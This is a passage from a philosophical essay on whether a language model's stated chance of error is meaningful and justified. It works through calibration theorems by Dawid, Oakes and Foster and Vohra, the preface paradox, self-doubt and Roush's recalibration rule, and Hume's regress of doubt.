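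Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, build on this kind of check. When two prediction methods disagree about many cases, those cases form a group, and data on that group will show that at least one method is wrong and help to correct it. Two methods therefore can't remain equally well supported while making very different predictions about a large share of a population. This is reassuring for a developer who needs error estimates for thousands of answers, but Roth and Tolbert accept that it doesn't settle the probability for one individual.

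Narrowing the population further doesn't settle which error rate applies either. The question about Westphalia also belongs with questions about seventeenth-century treaties and with questions about treaties that ended long wars. Dawid sees no general reason for the rates to approach a stable value as the groups get narrower. The narrowest group contains only the one answer, so its error rate is 0% or 100%.

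Dawid also tries the opposite direction, starting with a forecaster's probabilities for individual events and requiring them to be calibrated in every group that can be picked out using the information available to the forecaster. If that information includes past weather, for example, the forecasts must be calibrated on Tuesdays that follow two days of rain. This test is much stricter than ordinary calibration. Over an endless sequence of events, any two forecasters who use the same information and pass the test must come ever closer to agreeing. But changing the forecasts for any finite number of days would not affect whether a forecaster passes, so the test doesn't fix a value for any particular event. There is also no general method of forecasting that is sure to pass however the events turn out.

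This problem arises even when a model isn't judging itself. A historian with the complete answer key could calculate the error rate for every population that includes the Westphalia question and still not find a single figure between 0 and 1 that belonged to the answer "1648". Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the problem affect not only the frequency interpretation of probability but also the other main interpretations, including the subjectivist one.

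Externalists can still say what would make the model's 10% error estimate accurate, but they have to specify a population. On a given set of questions, for instance, the estimate is accurate if one in ten of the answers the model labels "10%" is wrong. The facts then determine whether the estimate is accurate, but not whether this was the right set of questions to consider.

### What externalists have to concede

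Even with a stated population, the reply shows only that a self-estimate has a definition. It depends on facts about correctness, so it is much less useful where no fact settles which answer is correct. Where such facts exist, a model may still have no way to find out whether its estimate matches them, as the example of the changed key shows.

Some externalists would claim that the reply can also show when an estimate is justified. According to reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, roughly one that yields mostly true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable. A reliabilist might say by analogy that a model is justified in reporting a 10% chance of error if the process behind its reports is well calibrated. The model with 100 answers would then be justified under the original key but not under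 the changed one, even though the model is the same in both cases.

Many philosophers find results like this hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a world in which a demon gives everyone false perceptions indistinguishable from ours. The victims form their perceptual beliefs through an unreliable process, but they have the same experiences as we do, so they seem just as justified. If that is right, the model must be equally justified under both keys, and its calibration can't be what justifies it. A reliabilist can deny that the victims are justified. Others judge the victims' perception by its reliability in our world, but this is little help to a user who doesn't know which key is the real one.

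Laurence BonJour's example of Norman the clairvoyant suggests that reliability is not enough to justify a belief. Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it, or that anyone could. One day it leads him to believe that the President is in New York. Most people would hesitate to call this belief justified, even though a reliable process produced it. A calibrated model with no evidence about its past performance seems to be in much the same position. Jack Lyons offers the reliabilist response that a faculty can justify such beliefs only if it developed through learning and innate constraints, whereas Norman's seems to have appeared from nowhere. Models acquire their confidence reports through training, so they might fare better than Norman on this account, though it is unclear what would count as an innate constraint in a model.

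The person guessing at the covered coin doesn't face this difficulty, because she knows that the coin is fair and can give that as her reason for saying 50%. A model might have comparable reasons for its 10%, but the calibration of its reports doesn't provide them.

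## The view that the estimate expresses only the model's own degree of belief

On the subjective view, a model that answers "1648" and adds "10% chance that I am wrong" expresses a credence of 0.9 that the Peace of Westphalia dates from 1648. The answer is wrong if the peace dates from any other year, so the model's error probability is one minus its credence in the answer, and the model doesn't need a separate opinion about its own performance. Its "10% chance that I am wrong" amounts to "10% chance that it was some other year", which doesn't mention errors or standards of correctness.

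The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti was a leading advocate of this view of probability. Dawid (2018), in *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity*, quotes his claim that "Objective probability never exists" and explains that de Finetti took probability to be a feature of a person's description of the world. A person's credence in an event is defined as the price, as a fraction of the prize, at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays the prize if the event happens. Their credences are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, if no set of trades they consider fair is certain to lose them money.

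Someone who has a credence of 0.9 in "1648" but puts the chance of being wrong at 20% will accept bets that are certain to lose money. They would pay 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the year is 1648, and 20 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it isn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so they would spend $1.10 to receive $1. If they put the chance of error at 5% instead, they would sell the two tickets for a total of 95 cents and then owe a dollar. With a credence of 0.9, only an error estimate of 10% avoids a certain loss.

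This view seriously challenges premise 2 of the circularity objection, that an estimate has meaning only in relation to a standard of correctness. Someone can set the price of a bet on the year without looking the year up, which is necessary only to settle the bet.

The view requires the model to have a credence, which Keeling and Street consider plausible but unproven. On this view, an estimate can also be coherent but very inaccurate. Joseph Kadane, in a comment on Dawid's 1982 article, imagines a person who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day. This person is coherent, though Kadane expects them to be wrong within days. A model could likewise coherently assign each of its answers a 10% chance of error and be wrong about most of them.

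### Believing every claim and expecting mistakes

Suppose an author has written a book of 100 claims. She has researched and believes each one, yet in the preface she apologizes for the mistakes that surely remain. Philosophers call this the preface paradox. If belief is all or nothing, her beliefs are inconsistent, because the 100 claims can't all be true if at least one is false.

The conflict disappears if she has credences instead. If she gives each of the 100 claims a credence of 0.95, she should expect 100 × 0.05 = 5 errors. If she also regards the claims as independent, her credence that all of them are true should be 0.95^100, or about 0.006. She can therefore be 95% confident of each claim and about 99.4% confident that the book contains a mistake.

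Her estimate is hard to reconcile with the circularity objection, according to which a self-estimate is either idle or empty. The estimate isn't idle, because she doesn't know which claims are wrong and would remove them if she did. She also calculated it from her credences in the claims, so it isn't empty.

The expected number of errors is 5 whether or not the claims are independent, but the likely range depends heavily on independence. If the claims are independent, the book will contain between 3 and 7 errors about three-quarters of the time. If she copied all 100 from a single reference work that she thinks has a 5% chance of being wrong throughout, the book will contain either no errors or 100. Her expectation of 5 is still coherent, although she knows she will not find exactly 5.

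People who doubt their own calibration have reason to expect their errors to be correlated. Harrison (1977), in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis*, argues that someone who is unsure whether their probabilities will match the observed frequencies will never regard two events as independent. Presumably this is because a mistake on the first question suggests that they are overconfident on the second too.

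### A forecaster who is certain of being calibrated

Someone with coherent credences can also ask whether they should expect to be calibrated. Dawid answered this in 1982 for a weather forecaster who makes one forecast a day. His theorem has two main conditions: the forecaster must have coherent credences about everything he might ever observe, and each forecast must be his credence given all he has learned so far, including the outcome of every earlier forecast.

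We can test the forecaster on days picked by any rule that uses only information available before the day's weather, such as picking the days when his forecast is close to 30%. If the rule picks infinitely many days, his credence is 1 that the gap between the share of rainy days among them and his average forecast for them will approach zero, so he is certain that he will be calibrated in the long run.

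The reason is that the forecaster expects the gap between outcome and forecast to average zero. If rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, then after a forecast of 30% the gap is 0.7 if it rains and −0.3 if it doesn't, so he expects an average of 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. His forecast already takes earlier outcomes into account, so he expects the next gap to average zero whatever the earlier gaps were. To him, the running total of the gaps is a martingale, like a gambler's total winnings in a fair game.

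In such a game the gains and losses tend to cancel. Each gap has a variance of at most 1/4, so the average gap over n test days has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n). This bound is 0.05 after 100 days and 0.005 after 10,000. Dawid proves the stronger result that the average converges to zero with probability 1. He divides the gap on the nth test day by n and adds up the results. The variance of this sum never exceeds π²/24, however many days he includes, so the convergence follows from standard theorems about martingales.

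All the probabilities in this argument are the forecaster's own. Suppose he thinks that rain falls independently each day with a fixed but unknown probability, and that every value of this probability is equally likely. After r rainy days out of n, his forecast is (r + 1)/(n + 2), so 5 rainy days out of 10 give 6/12, or 50%. If the weather alternates between wet and dry forever, his forecasts stay near 50% and half the days are rainy, so he passes the ordinary calibration test. But his forecast is also about 50% on days after rain, when it never rains. He therefore fails a calibration test limited to those days, although he was certain he would pass it.

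### Why Dawid thought the theorem damaging

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on many days over many years, and it rains on only 20% of those days. Most people would advise him to say 20% in future. But 30% is already his credence given everything he knows, including this poor record. He can't coherently give the same event two probabilities on the same information, so he has to attribute the record to bad luck.

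Dawid describes a forecaster who each day names a temperature that he thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to exceed or fall below. Suppose the maximum is higher than the temperature he named on 80 of 100 days. By the forecaster's own credences, the chance of this happening on at least 80 days was less than one in a billion. Yet a coherent forecaster must discount the possibility that he is miscalibrated, however strong such evidence becomes.

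This conflicts with what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, that nobody should give probability zero to something that could happen. Dawid allows exceptions for possibilities we can safely ignore, such as a dart hitting one exactly specified point on a board. But miscalibration is common, and people can't safely ignore it. Dawid wrote that his "confidence in the universal applicability of the theory of coherence is shaken".

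Kadane accepted the theorem but was less troubled by it. To satisfy its conditions, a person would have to foresee every observation and every new meteorological theory, decide in advance how to respond to each, and never forget anything. Kadane thought that someone who had done all this could reasonably expect to learn everything that can be learned about the weather. He also complained that Dawid didn't say which finite run of outcomes should change the forecaster's mind, given that none can contradict a claim about the infinite future.

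Kadane's first point makes the theorem less worrying for actual forecasters, and presumably for language models, which are unlikely to have a nearly complete set of coherent credences. But it is an awkward defence of coherence as an ideal, since it suggests that forecasters can take their own miscalibration seriously only because they fall short of that ideal.

Dawid proposed treating one's own credences as tentatively as doctors would treat a statistical system for medical diagnosis, which they would modify or discard once it was clearly miscalibrated. He conceded that this is incoherent and might not improve the forecasts. People who use a language model can easily treat its estimate of 10% this way, since they have credences of their own and can take the estimate as one more piece of evidence. It is harder to see how the model could do so if the estimate already expresses all the information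 it has.

### An event that happens only if the forecast is low

Dawid thought it "doubtful, although not impossible" that a coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever the weather did. Such a forecaster's certainty of its own calibration would be harmless. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that no such forecaster can exist. He supposed that the probability of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it. After a forecast of 40%, for instance, it might rain with probability 90%. The share of rainy days among those with a 40% forecast then approaches 90%, and every other forecast can be miscalibrated in the same way.

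Dawid replied in the same issue of the journal with "The impossibility of inductive inference". *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) describes the reply as a different proof of the same result. Later authors usually replace the version in Oakes's note with a simpler one, in which an event happens exactly when its forecast probability is below one half. A traffic forecast could work like this if drivers avoided a road whenever the announced chance of a jam was 50% or more and crowded onto it otherwise.

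| Forecast | Does the event happen? | Share of such events that happen | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Yes | 100% | 100 |
| 30% | Yes | 100% | 70 |
| 49% | Yes | 100% | 51 |
| 50% | No | 0% | 50 |
| 90% | No | 0% | 90 |
| 100% | No | 0% | 100 |

If an event happens on every day with a forecast below 50% and on no other day, the average forecast is at least 50 points too low on the days when the event happens and at least 50 points too high on the days when it doesn't. Varying the forecast from day to day doesn't help, because the forecaster must keep giving forecasts below 50%, or forecasts of 50% or more, endlessly.

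Sources credit this version to different people. V'yugin calls it Oakes's example, and Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, credits both Oakes and Dawid. But the rule doesn't appear in Oakes's note, where nature decides the outcome partly by chance. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, refer to Dawid's reply to Oakes and trace the argument back at least to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963. Putnam was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, explains that Putnam took Carnap to be aiming at a machine that could learn anything, and used a diagonal argument to prove that no such machine is possible. Such an argument uses a method's own predictions to construct a sequence that the method gets wrong. The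 idea therefore seems to be Putnam's, and its use against calibration seems to date from the 1985 exchange between Oakes and Dawid.

A language model can face the same problem. Suppose someone asks for its confidence in the sentence "The model's reported confidence in this sentence is below 50%". If the model reports 30%, the sentence is true, and if it reports 70%, the sentence is false. No single number would be calibrated, because the report determines whether the sentence is true. This holds even if the model has full information about how the sentence works and receives the result immediately after each attempt.

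The subjective view cannot easily explain this case. A model that knew the rule and decided to report 30% would then be certain that the sentence was true, so 30% would not be its credence. But the case is quite unlike the answer "1648", because the date of the peace does not depend on the confidence the model reports.

### How often forecasters fail

Mark Schervish, who also commented on Oakes's note, showed that every forecaster is miscalibrated on uncountably many sequences of outcomes. He also found uncountably many that defeat every computable forecasting method. Dawid responded that such sequences must still be sparse in some sense, because every computable Bayesian forecaster assigns them a combined probability of zero.

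Belot shows that, in another standard sense, the failures are the overwhelming majority. He imagines two players who build an endless sequence of snowy and snowless days by taking turns to add a finite string. The second player tries to make a particular forecaster fail. On each turn she makes it snow exactly when the forecast is below one half, and she continues until the average gap, on either the low-forecast or the high-forecast days, is at least 0.25. The first player can't stop her from doing this on every turn, so the gaps never settle at zero. Because she has a winning strategy, a theorem in topology implies that the sequences on which the forecaster is calibrated form a "meagre" set, which topologists treat as negligible.

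A typical sequence in this sense need not be probable. For example, a forecaster who always says 50% about the tosses of a fair coin is calibrated with probability 1, because half of the tosses come up heads in the long run. Yet by Belot's result, the set of sequences on which he is calibrated is meagre. The result therefore gives developers little reason to expect a language model to be miscalibrated on any real set of questions.

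Belot accepts that the result creates no special problem for practical statisticians. He objects to the claim that rationality requires coherent credences. If it does, rational forecasters must be certain they will succeed at a task even when they know that failure is typical among the possibilities they are considering. How worrying this is depends on whether topology is a good guide to which possibilities to take seriously, and the coin example suggests that it often isn't.

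### What randomizing changes

Nature can use the rule about forecasts below one half only if it sees the forecast before fixing the outcome. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, remove this advantage by letting the forecaster draw each forecast at random. Nature may still know the forecaster's method and everything that has happened so far. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe it as an adversary that sees all the forecaster's activity except the randomization. Under these rules, a forecaster can bring the announced probabilities and the observed frequencies as close together as desired, whatever sequence nature chooses. Belot notes that randomizing would make no difference if nature could see the number drawn.

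*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) explains that the method works by making today's errors tend to offset past ones. Suppose a forecaster states the chance of rain only in multiples of 10%. It has rained on 4 more of the days he gave 60% than his forecasts implied, and on 4 fewer of the days he gave 70%. Today he tosses a fair coin to choose between 60% and 70%.

| Today's weather | If he says 60% | If he says 70% | Average change in the size of his errors |
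|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Excess grows from 4 to 4.4 | Shortfall shrinks from 4 to 3.7 | (0.4 − 0.3)/2 = +0.05 |
| No rain | Excess shrinks from 4 to 3.4 | Shortfall grows from 4 to 4.7 | (−0.6 + 0.7)/2 = +0.05 |

Nature's choice does not affect the average. The remaining 0.05 comes from the spacing of the forecasts, and it would fall to 0.005 if he used multiples of 1%. If the two accumulated errors were unequal, he could use a biased coin. If one of his forecasts has no accumulated error, he can use that one. Otherwise, two neighbouring forecasts must have accumulated errors in opposite directions, because a forecast of 0% can never be too high and one of 100% can never be too low, and he can use that pair.

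Randomizing doesn't remove the error entirely if the forecaster uses a fixed grid. V'yugin proved that an adversary choosing the outcomes can then force a calibration error of at least a quarter of the spacing, or 2.5 percentage points for multiples of 10%. To make the error arbitrarily small, the forecaster must use finer and finer grids. Hart (2022) shows that N³ forecasts guarantee a calibration error of at most 1/N, so 1,000 forecasts suffice for an error of 0.1 and 8,000 for 0.05.

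Hart's 1995 proof treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and nature. If nature had to reveal its strategy first, including any randomizing, the forecaster could work out the probability of rain each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest value on his grid. He would then be calibrated apart from rounding and some chance variation. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, a player who can randomize does just as well without seeing the opponent's strategy first. So the forecaster must have a randomized strategy that works whatever nature does.

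A forecaster can also be calibrated without randomizing if we relax the definition of calibration. Foster and Hart pool nearby forecasts, so that 69.9% and 70% count as nearly the same. If an event happens exactly when its forecast is below 50%, a forecaster could alternate between 49.9% and 50%. The event would then happen every second day, and the pooled forecasts would be almost exactly right. The impossibility therefore depends on treating forecasts on either side of a sharp line as completely different, which matters little to anyone who would act the same way on both.

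Foster and Vohra (2011) point out in *Calibration* that a forecaster needs no knowledge of the weather to obtain these guarantees. Foster and Hart say that "backcasting" would be a better name for the method, since it only repairs the past record. The forecaster in the table tosses a coin to choose between 60% and 70%, and neither number need be his credence in rain. This is a problem for anyone who treats calibration as evidence that a report expresses a belief, because a forecaster can guarantee good calibration with numbers he doesn't believe. Forecasters who honestly report coherent credences can also be badly calibrated.

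### Late answers and missing answers

Dawid's forecaster and Foster and Vohra's can both announce a probability before they know whether it will rain, but they need to find out afterwards. Even a long delay can be harmless. Suppose Dawid's forecaster learns each day's weather a week late, just in time to forecast for the same day of the following week. We can split his forecasts into seven series, one for each day of the week. Before each Monday's forecast he knows what happened on every earlier Monday, so Dawid's theorem applies to the Monday series, and likewise to the other six. He can therefore still be certain of being calibrated in the long run.

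A language model typically gets no such feedback on its answers to users, so no method of choosing its reports can guarantee calibration, with or without randomizing. Suppose a model's answers have an average confidence of 0.8. If every answer is right, that average is 20 percentage points too low, and if every answer is wrong, it is 80 points too high. Whatever the average confidence is, one of these two errors must be at least 50 points. A forecaster with feedback could notice the error and adjust, but this model, like the one with the changed answer key, would report the same confidence whether its answers were right or wrong. It could avoid the problem by choosing the answers themselves at random, but then they would not use any information it has about the questions.

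A model without feedback may not even expect its own estimates to be calibrated. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews when a coherent person should expect to be calibrated. With feedback on all previous events, they should always expect it. Without feedback, and for events whose order makes no difference to their probabilities, they should expect it only if they regard the events as independent.

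A model's degrees of belief can be coherent but miscalibrated when its answers share a source, as with the author who copied all her claims from one reference work. Suppose a model takes 100 dates from a single chronology, with a credence of 0.95 that every date in it is right and 0.05 that every date is wrong. It coherently reports a confidence of 0.95 in each answer. But it can work out in advance that either 100% or 0% of the answers will be correct, so its confidence is certain to be miscalibrated on this batch. If it learned whether the first answer was right before giving the second, it could correctly report a confidence of 1 or 0 in each of the other 99 dates.

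## Whether a model can doubt its own confidence, and where the doubting stops

On the subjective view, a model whose credence in the answer "1648" is 0.9 must put its chance of being wrong at 10%. This seems to leave it no way to doubt its own confidence, though people often doubt theirs. A doctor who has just made a diagnosis may become less sure of it when she remembers that she hasn't slept for 36 hours, even though she has learned nothing new about the patient. Similarly, a model might be 90% confident in an answer and then learn that only 70% of its answers at that confidence have been correct. If it can't take this into account without contradicting itself, its error estimates can only repeat its confidence.

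### Being sure and expecting to be wrong

The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls someone an anti-expert about a claim if they believe it and it is false, or don't believe it and it is true. We can think this of another person but not consistently of ourselves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-doubt explains. Suppose a model believes that the Peace of Westphalia dates from 1648 and knows that it believes this. To consider itself an anti-expert about the date, it would have to conclude that 1648 is wrong, which contradicts its belief.

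Andy Egan and Adam Elga extended this result to degrees of belief, and to people who know their own beliefs well but not perfectly. The entry also gives a much milder case of self-doubt. Suppose a model is more than 99% sure of an answer and knows this, but also assigns a probability of more than 5% to being badly wrong about it, meaning that it is either more than 99% sure of a false answer or less than 1% sure of a true one. Since it knows that it is more than 99% sure, it can be badly wrong only if the answer is false. It must therefore assign a probability of more than 5% to the answer's being false. That puts its confidence in the answer below 95%, which contradicts the assumption that it is above 99%.

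Imperfect self-knowledge doesn't help much. The model assigns less than 1% probability to the answer being false, so to reach 5% it would have to assign more than 4% to the possibility that its own credence is below 0.01. A model that unsure of its own credences would have trouble correcting them.

The same constraint applies to error rates. A coherent model with a credence of 0.9 in each of 100 answers must expect 10 errors. It can, for example, assign a probability of one-third to making 30 errors, but then it must assign the remaining two-thirds to making none. The model can therefore be unsure whether it is calibrated, but it can't expect to be overconfident on balance.

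Egan and Elga recommend that people with evidence of their own anti-expertise revise the belief in question. They can then say that they were anti-experts without saying that they still are. The encyclopedia's entry objects that a fault in someone's past self gives them no reason to change what they believe now. If the fault is in their present self, they have a reason to revise, but they can't coherently admit the fault.

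Egan and Elga also discuss a teacher whose memory is getting worse. He thinks a student is called Sarah, then overhears someone call her Kate. If he has already allowed for his poor memory, his credence in "Sarah" might be 0.90 instead of 0.99, and the new evidence will affect him more. For instance, if he is 20 times as likely to hear "Kate" when the student isn't Sarah as when she is, his credence falls from 0.99 to 0.83, or from 0.90 to 0.31. According to the entry, this shows only that contrary evidence has more effect on people who are already less sure. It doesn't answer the original question of why a bad memory should have lowered his credence from 0.99 to 0.90.

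Some philosophers think evidence of incompetence can be so overwhelming that people should believe they are anti-experts, even if this makes their beliefs incoherent. That conclusion would be unwelcome to a developer who wants a model's probabilities to be both coherent and responsive to its track record.

### Comparing a credence with a calibration curve

Roush, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, responds by separating two kinds of probability. One is a person's credence in a claim q, written P(q). The other is the objective probability that q is true when the person has a particular credence in it, written PR. This could be a long-run frequency, for example. The calibration curve relates the two:

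PR(q given P(q) = x) = y.

Her rule, which she calls Cal, concerns someone who learns both their credence and the matching point on the curve:

P(q given that P(q) = x and PR(q given P(q) = x) = y) = y.

If a model holds a claim with credence x, and claims it holds at x are true with probability y, it should change its credence to y. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in the answer "1648" and learns that only 70% of the answers it holds at 0.9 are correct. It should lower its credence to 0.7, which raises its estimated chance of error from 10% to 30%. The correction can also be upward. If 75% of the answers a model holds at 0.6 are correct, it should raise its credence in them to 0.75.

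The argument for Cal relies on the Principal Principle, David Lewis's proposed link between credence and chance. Someone who knows that a bent coin has a 70% chance of landing heads should have a credence of 0.7 in heads. Likewise, if a model's credence in an answer is 0.9, and the objective probability of the answer given that credence is 0.7, then the objective probability of the answer seems to be 0.7, and the model's credence should match it. Moving from the conditional probability to the unconditional one assumes that when the model has a given credence, the objective probability that it has that credence is 1. Roush points out in a later manuscript, *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (2017), that a conditional version of the Principal Principle gives the same result without this assumption.

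Cal may seem to conflict with a principle that David Christensen calls Self-Respect, according to which your credence in a claim, given that you have credence x in it, should be x. Roush accepts this if you have no other relevant information, since merely noticing that you are confident is no reason to become less so. But she rejects a stronger version on which your credence should stay at x whatever else you learn. Her example is an eyewitness who is 95% sure that John is the murderer and then reads research showing that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident, which gives her a reason to doubt.

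Under Roush's rule, we treat our own credences much as we treat other people's. If Alice has a credence of 0.9 in a claim, and I think such claims are true only half the time when she is that confident, I should have a credence of 0.5, provided I have no other evidence. If Alice believes the same about her track record, she should also lower her credence to 0.5. A model should therefore treat its own credence of 0.9 as a well-informed user would.

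Roush's curve is for a particular claim, but developers estimate a model's curve from its answers to many questions. Anyone who uses their curve for "1648" therefore has to choose, once again, which population of questions to use.

### How much self-doubt is coherent

Roush argues that people can coherently have a high credence and also believe that such credences are unreliable, because the rules of probability don't dictate how credences must relate to objective probabilities. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in a claim who thinks its objective probability is 0.7 violates the Principal Principle, but that doesn't make them incoherent. The difference matters because people can use the standard rule for updating credences to correct a violation of the Principal Principle, but they can't apply that rule to a contradiction.

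Roush concedes that Cal appears coherent only if people know their own credences imperfectly. Otherwise, someone who was certain that their credence was 0.9 and that the curve gave 0.7 would need to have both credences at once. She doesn't think rationality requires perfect self-knowledge. She argues that a person's credence is an empirical matter, like the number of people infected with swine flu. This seems at least as reasonable for language models, whose credences, if they have any, are hard to measure.

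However, if a model that follows Cal has only slightly imperfect self-knowledge, it can doubt its own confidence very little. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.99 to the combined claim that its credence in an answer is 0.9 and that its curve has the value 0.7 at 0.9. Under Cal, its credence in the answer can be at most 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.01 = 0.703, so it can't be 0.9.

Cal makes more sense as a rule for learning. Before the model sees its record, it may give a probability of one-third that the curve's value is 0.7 and two-thirds that it is 1, which averages to 0.9. When it learns that the value is 0.7, it lowers its credence to 0.7. It never has a credence of 0.9 while convinced that 0.9 is too high. The rule therefore lets a model correct its confidence, although Egan and Elga are still right that a coherent model can't keep a credence it considers too high.

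### When the curve is uncertain

A model will rarely know its calibration curve exactly. Suppose it has a credence of 0.9 in an answer, then gets evidence that it is equally likely to be right about 90% or 70% of the answers it holds with that credence. Its new credence should be the average, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8. If stronger evidence of calibration raised the probability of the 90% figure to 0.8, the new credence would be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86.

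Roush applies this reasoning to a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to fly an extra fifty miles, and is 99% sure of it. She notices that she is at 10,500 feet. Above 10,000 feet, people can suffer from hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs their thinking, usually without their noticing. Roush supposes that half the people at this altitude have it. If the pilot's calculation was reliable, she should remain 99% sure. If it wasn't, Roush assumes that the objective probability that she has enough fuel could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5. Her new credence should be 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.745. If the chance that she was unreliable were 70%, it would be about 0.65.

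The result depends heavily on how often an unreliable calculation is right. A figure of 0.5 is natural for a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is enough fuel, but the figure should be lower for a question about a year, which has many possible wrong answers. Suppose a model is 90% sure of "1648" and learns that its reasoning had an even chance of being unreliable. If unreliable reasoning finds the right year only 5% of the time, the model's credence in "1648" should fall to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475.

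Roush stresses how little the pilot knows about her own calibration curve. The pilot doesn't know whether she has hypoxia, or whether it would make her overestimate or underestimate the fuel. Her errors may not follow a pattern, in which case her confidence would not indicate any particular probability. A good estimate of even one part of the curve takes a lot of information.

### Why the same curve can't correct an answer twice

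Suppose a model has lowered its confidence in some answers from 0.9 to 0.7. It then looks up 0.7 on the same curve and finds that answers at this confidence are right only 60% of the time. If it lowers its confidence to 0.6 and keeps repeating this, it may never settle on an estimate.

The mistake is to use evidence about one group of answers to correct another. The curve's value at 0.7 describes the answers that the model originally gave a confidence of 0.7, not those that started at 0.9. If 70 out of 100 answers that started at 0.9 are correct, then a confidence of 0.7 is calibrated for them, and lowering it to 0.6 makes the model underconfident by 10 percentage points.

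Roush compares this to ordinary evidence, which people use once and don't count again. To justify a further correction, the model would need data on answers that started at 0.9 and that it had already moved to 0.7. If developers marked 500 new answers of this kind and found only 65% correct, perhaps because the questions had become harder, the model would have a good reason to move to 0.65. But each further correction concerns a narrower group of answers, so relevant data soon run out. Roush suspects that people often reach this point after a single correction.

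She also thinks this explains part of what goes wrong when people constantly second-guess themselves, a habit psychologists associate with mood swings, indecision and procrastination. Each time these people ask "Am I reliable?", they are asking about a different judgment. They think it is the same question, so they don't notice that they no longer have the evidence to answer it.

### Whether the record overrides the evidence

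Critics worry that rules of this kind give too much weight to someone's past record and too little to the evidence about the question itself. Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz illustrate the worry with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. Anton and Ana see the same evidence. Anton evaluates it correctly and concludes that q is true, while Ana makes a mistake and concludes that q is false. Both then learn that people in their condition are right only 60% of the time.

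Under a simple calibration rule, your credence in your conclusion should equal the reliability you would have expected of your reasoning beforehand. Anton should then have a credence of 0.6 in q, and Ana a credence of 0.6 in not-q. It seems wrong that Anton gets no credit for having reasoned well. Sliwa and Horowitz consider a rule that applies the 60% to whichever conclusion the evidence supports. Under that rule, both Anton and Ana should have a credence of 0.6 in q.

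Roush objects that Ana can't follow this advice. She has misread the evidence, and she can't work out that she has misread it this time just from learning that she is right 60% of the time. Under Cal, she needs to know only her own credence and her calibration curve. Roush adds that Cal doesn't ignore the evidence, because the evidence shapes her credence, and her credence determines which point on the curve applies. If Anton's evidence leaves him 95% sure and Ana is only 70% sure of her conclusion, the corrections based on the curve can be very different.

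Roush's reply is a good answer to the charge that the record replaces the evidence. A rule that used only overall accuracy would assign a confidence of 0.78 to all 100 of the model's answers, whereas the model's calibration curve still distinguishes answers at 0.9 from answers at 0.6. But if Anton and Ana were both 90% sure and had the same curve, Cal would assign them the same credence in their opposite conclusions, even though Anton reasoned better. Someone who thinks rationality depends on what the evidence really supports will still be dissatisfied.

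Others deny that evidence about our own reliability should change our beliefs about the world at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a pilot, Aisha, who correctly works out that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then learns that pilots at her altitude get such calculations right only half the time. Her altitude doesn't affect how much fuel is in the tank, and a colleague on the ground who did the same calculation would have no reason to doubt it. Some philosophers conclude that Aisha should stay confident that she has enough fuel while doubting that her evidence supports that conclusion. But she would then have to believe that she had reached the truth by luck, and most people would think her reckless to set out for Hawaii.

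The problem is clearest when the evidence guarantees the conclusion, as in arithmetic. It is certain that 952 minus 55 is 897, whatever the model's record, and a coherent agent would give it a credence of 1. But if a model gets one in five such problems wrong and can't tell which ones, a user would be better off with a stated confidence of 80% than with a claim of certainty. The record is useful because the model may have failed to draw the conclusion its evidence supports.

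### Hume's regress

A model that uses its record to correct its confidence may make mistakes in interpreting that record too. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argues that doubts of this kind would destroy all belief if we followed reason alone. He says the rules of mathematics are certain, but people make mistakes in applying them. Mathematicians grow more confident each time they go over a proof, and more confident still when their friends approve it. Merchants arrange their accounts to make errors less likely, rather than relying only on an accountant's skill in adding long columns of figures.

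Hume concludes that we should always correct a judgment by considering how often our understanding has misled us. But our estimate of our own reliability is also a judgment that may be mistaken, so we should correct it too, along with every later correction. He thinks each new correction must weaken the original belief, even if it supports our earlier judgment, because it adds a further uncertainty. Since the corrections never end, the result is "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

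Defenders of the circularity objection can use this regress against a model that checks its answers by an imperfect method. By Hume's reasoning, doubts about the method would eventually reduce the model's confidence to zero.

Hume doesn't think anyone sincerely reaches this point. He says nature makes us judge as it makes us breathe and feel, and after a couple of steps the reasoning becomes so strained that it hardly affects us. He takes this to show that belief is more a matter of feeling than of thinking. Even if he is right about people, his answer doesn't show what is wrong with the argument. It also doesn't settle when a language model should stop, since a user can keep asking whether it is sure.

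### What one more doubt does

Suppose a model estimates that an answer has a 0.95 chance of being right, and that this estimate has a 0.9 chance of being sound. Multiplying the two to get 0.855 seems wrong, because by the same method ten doubts of this size would reduce 0.95 to about 0.33, and endless doubts would reduce it to 0.

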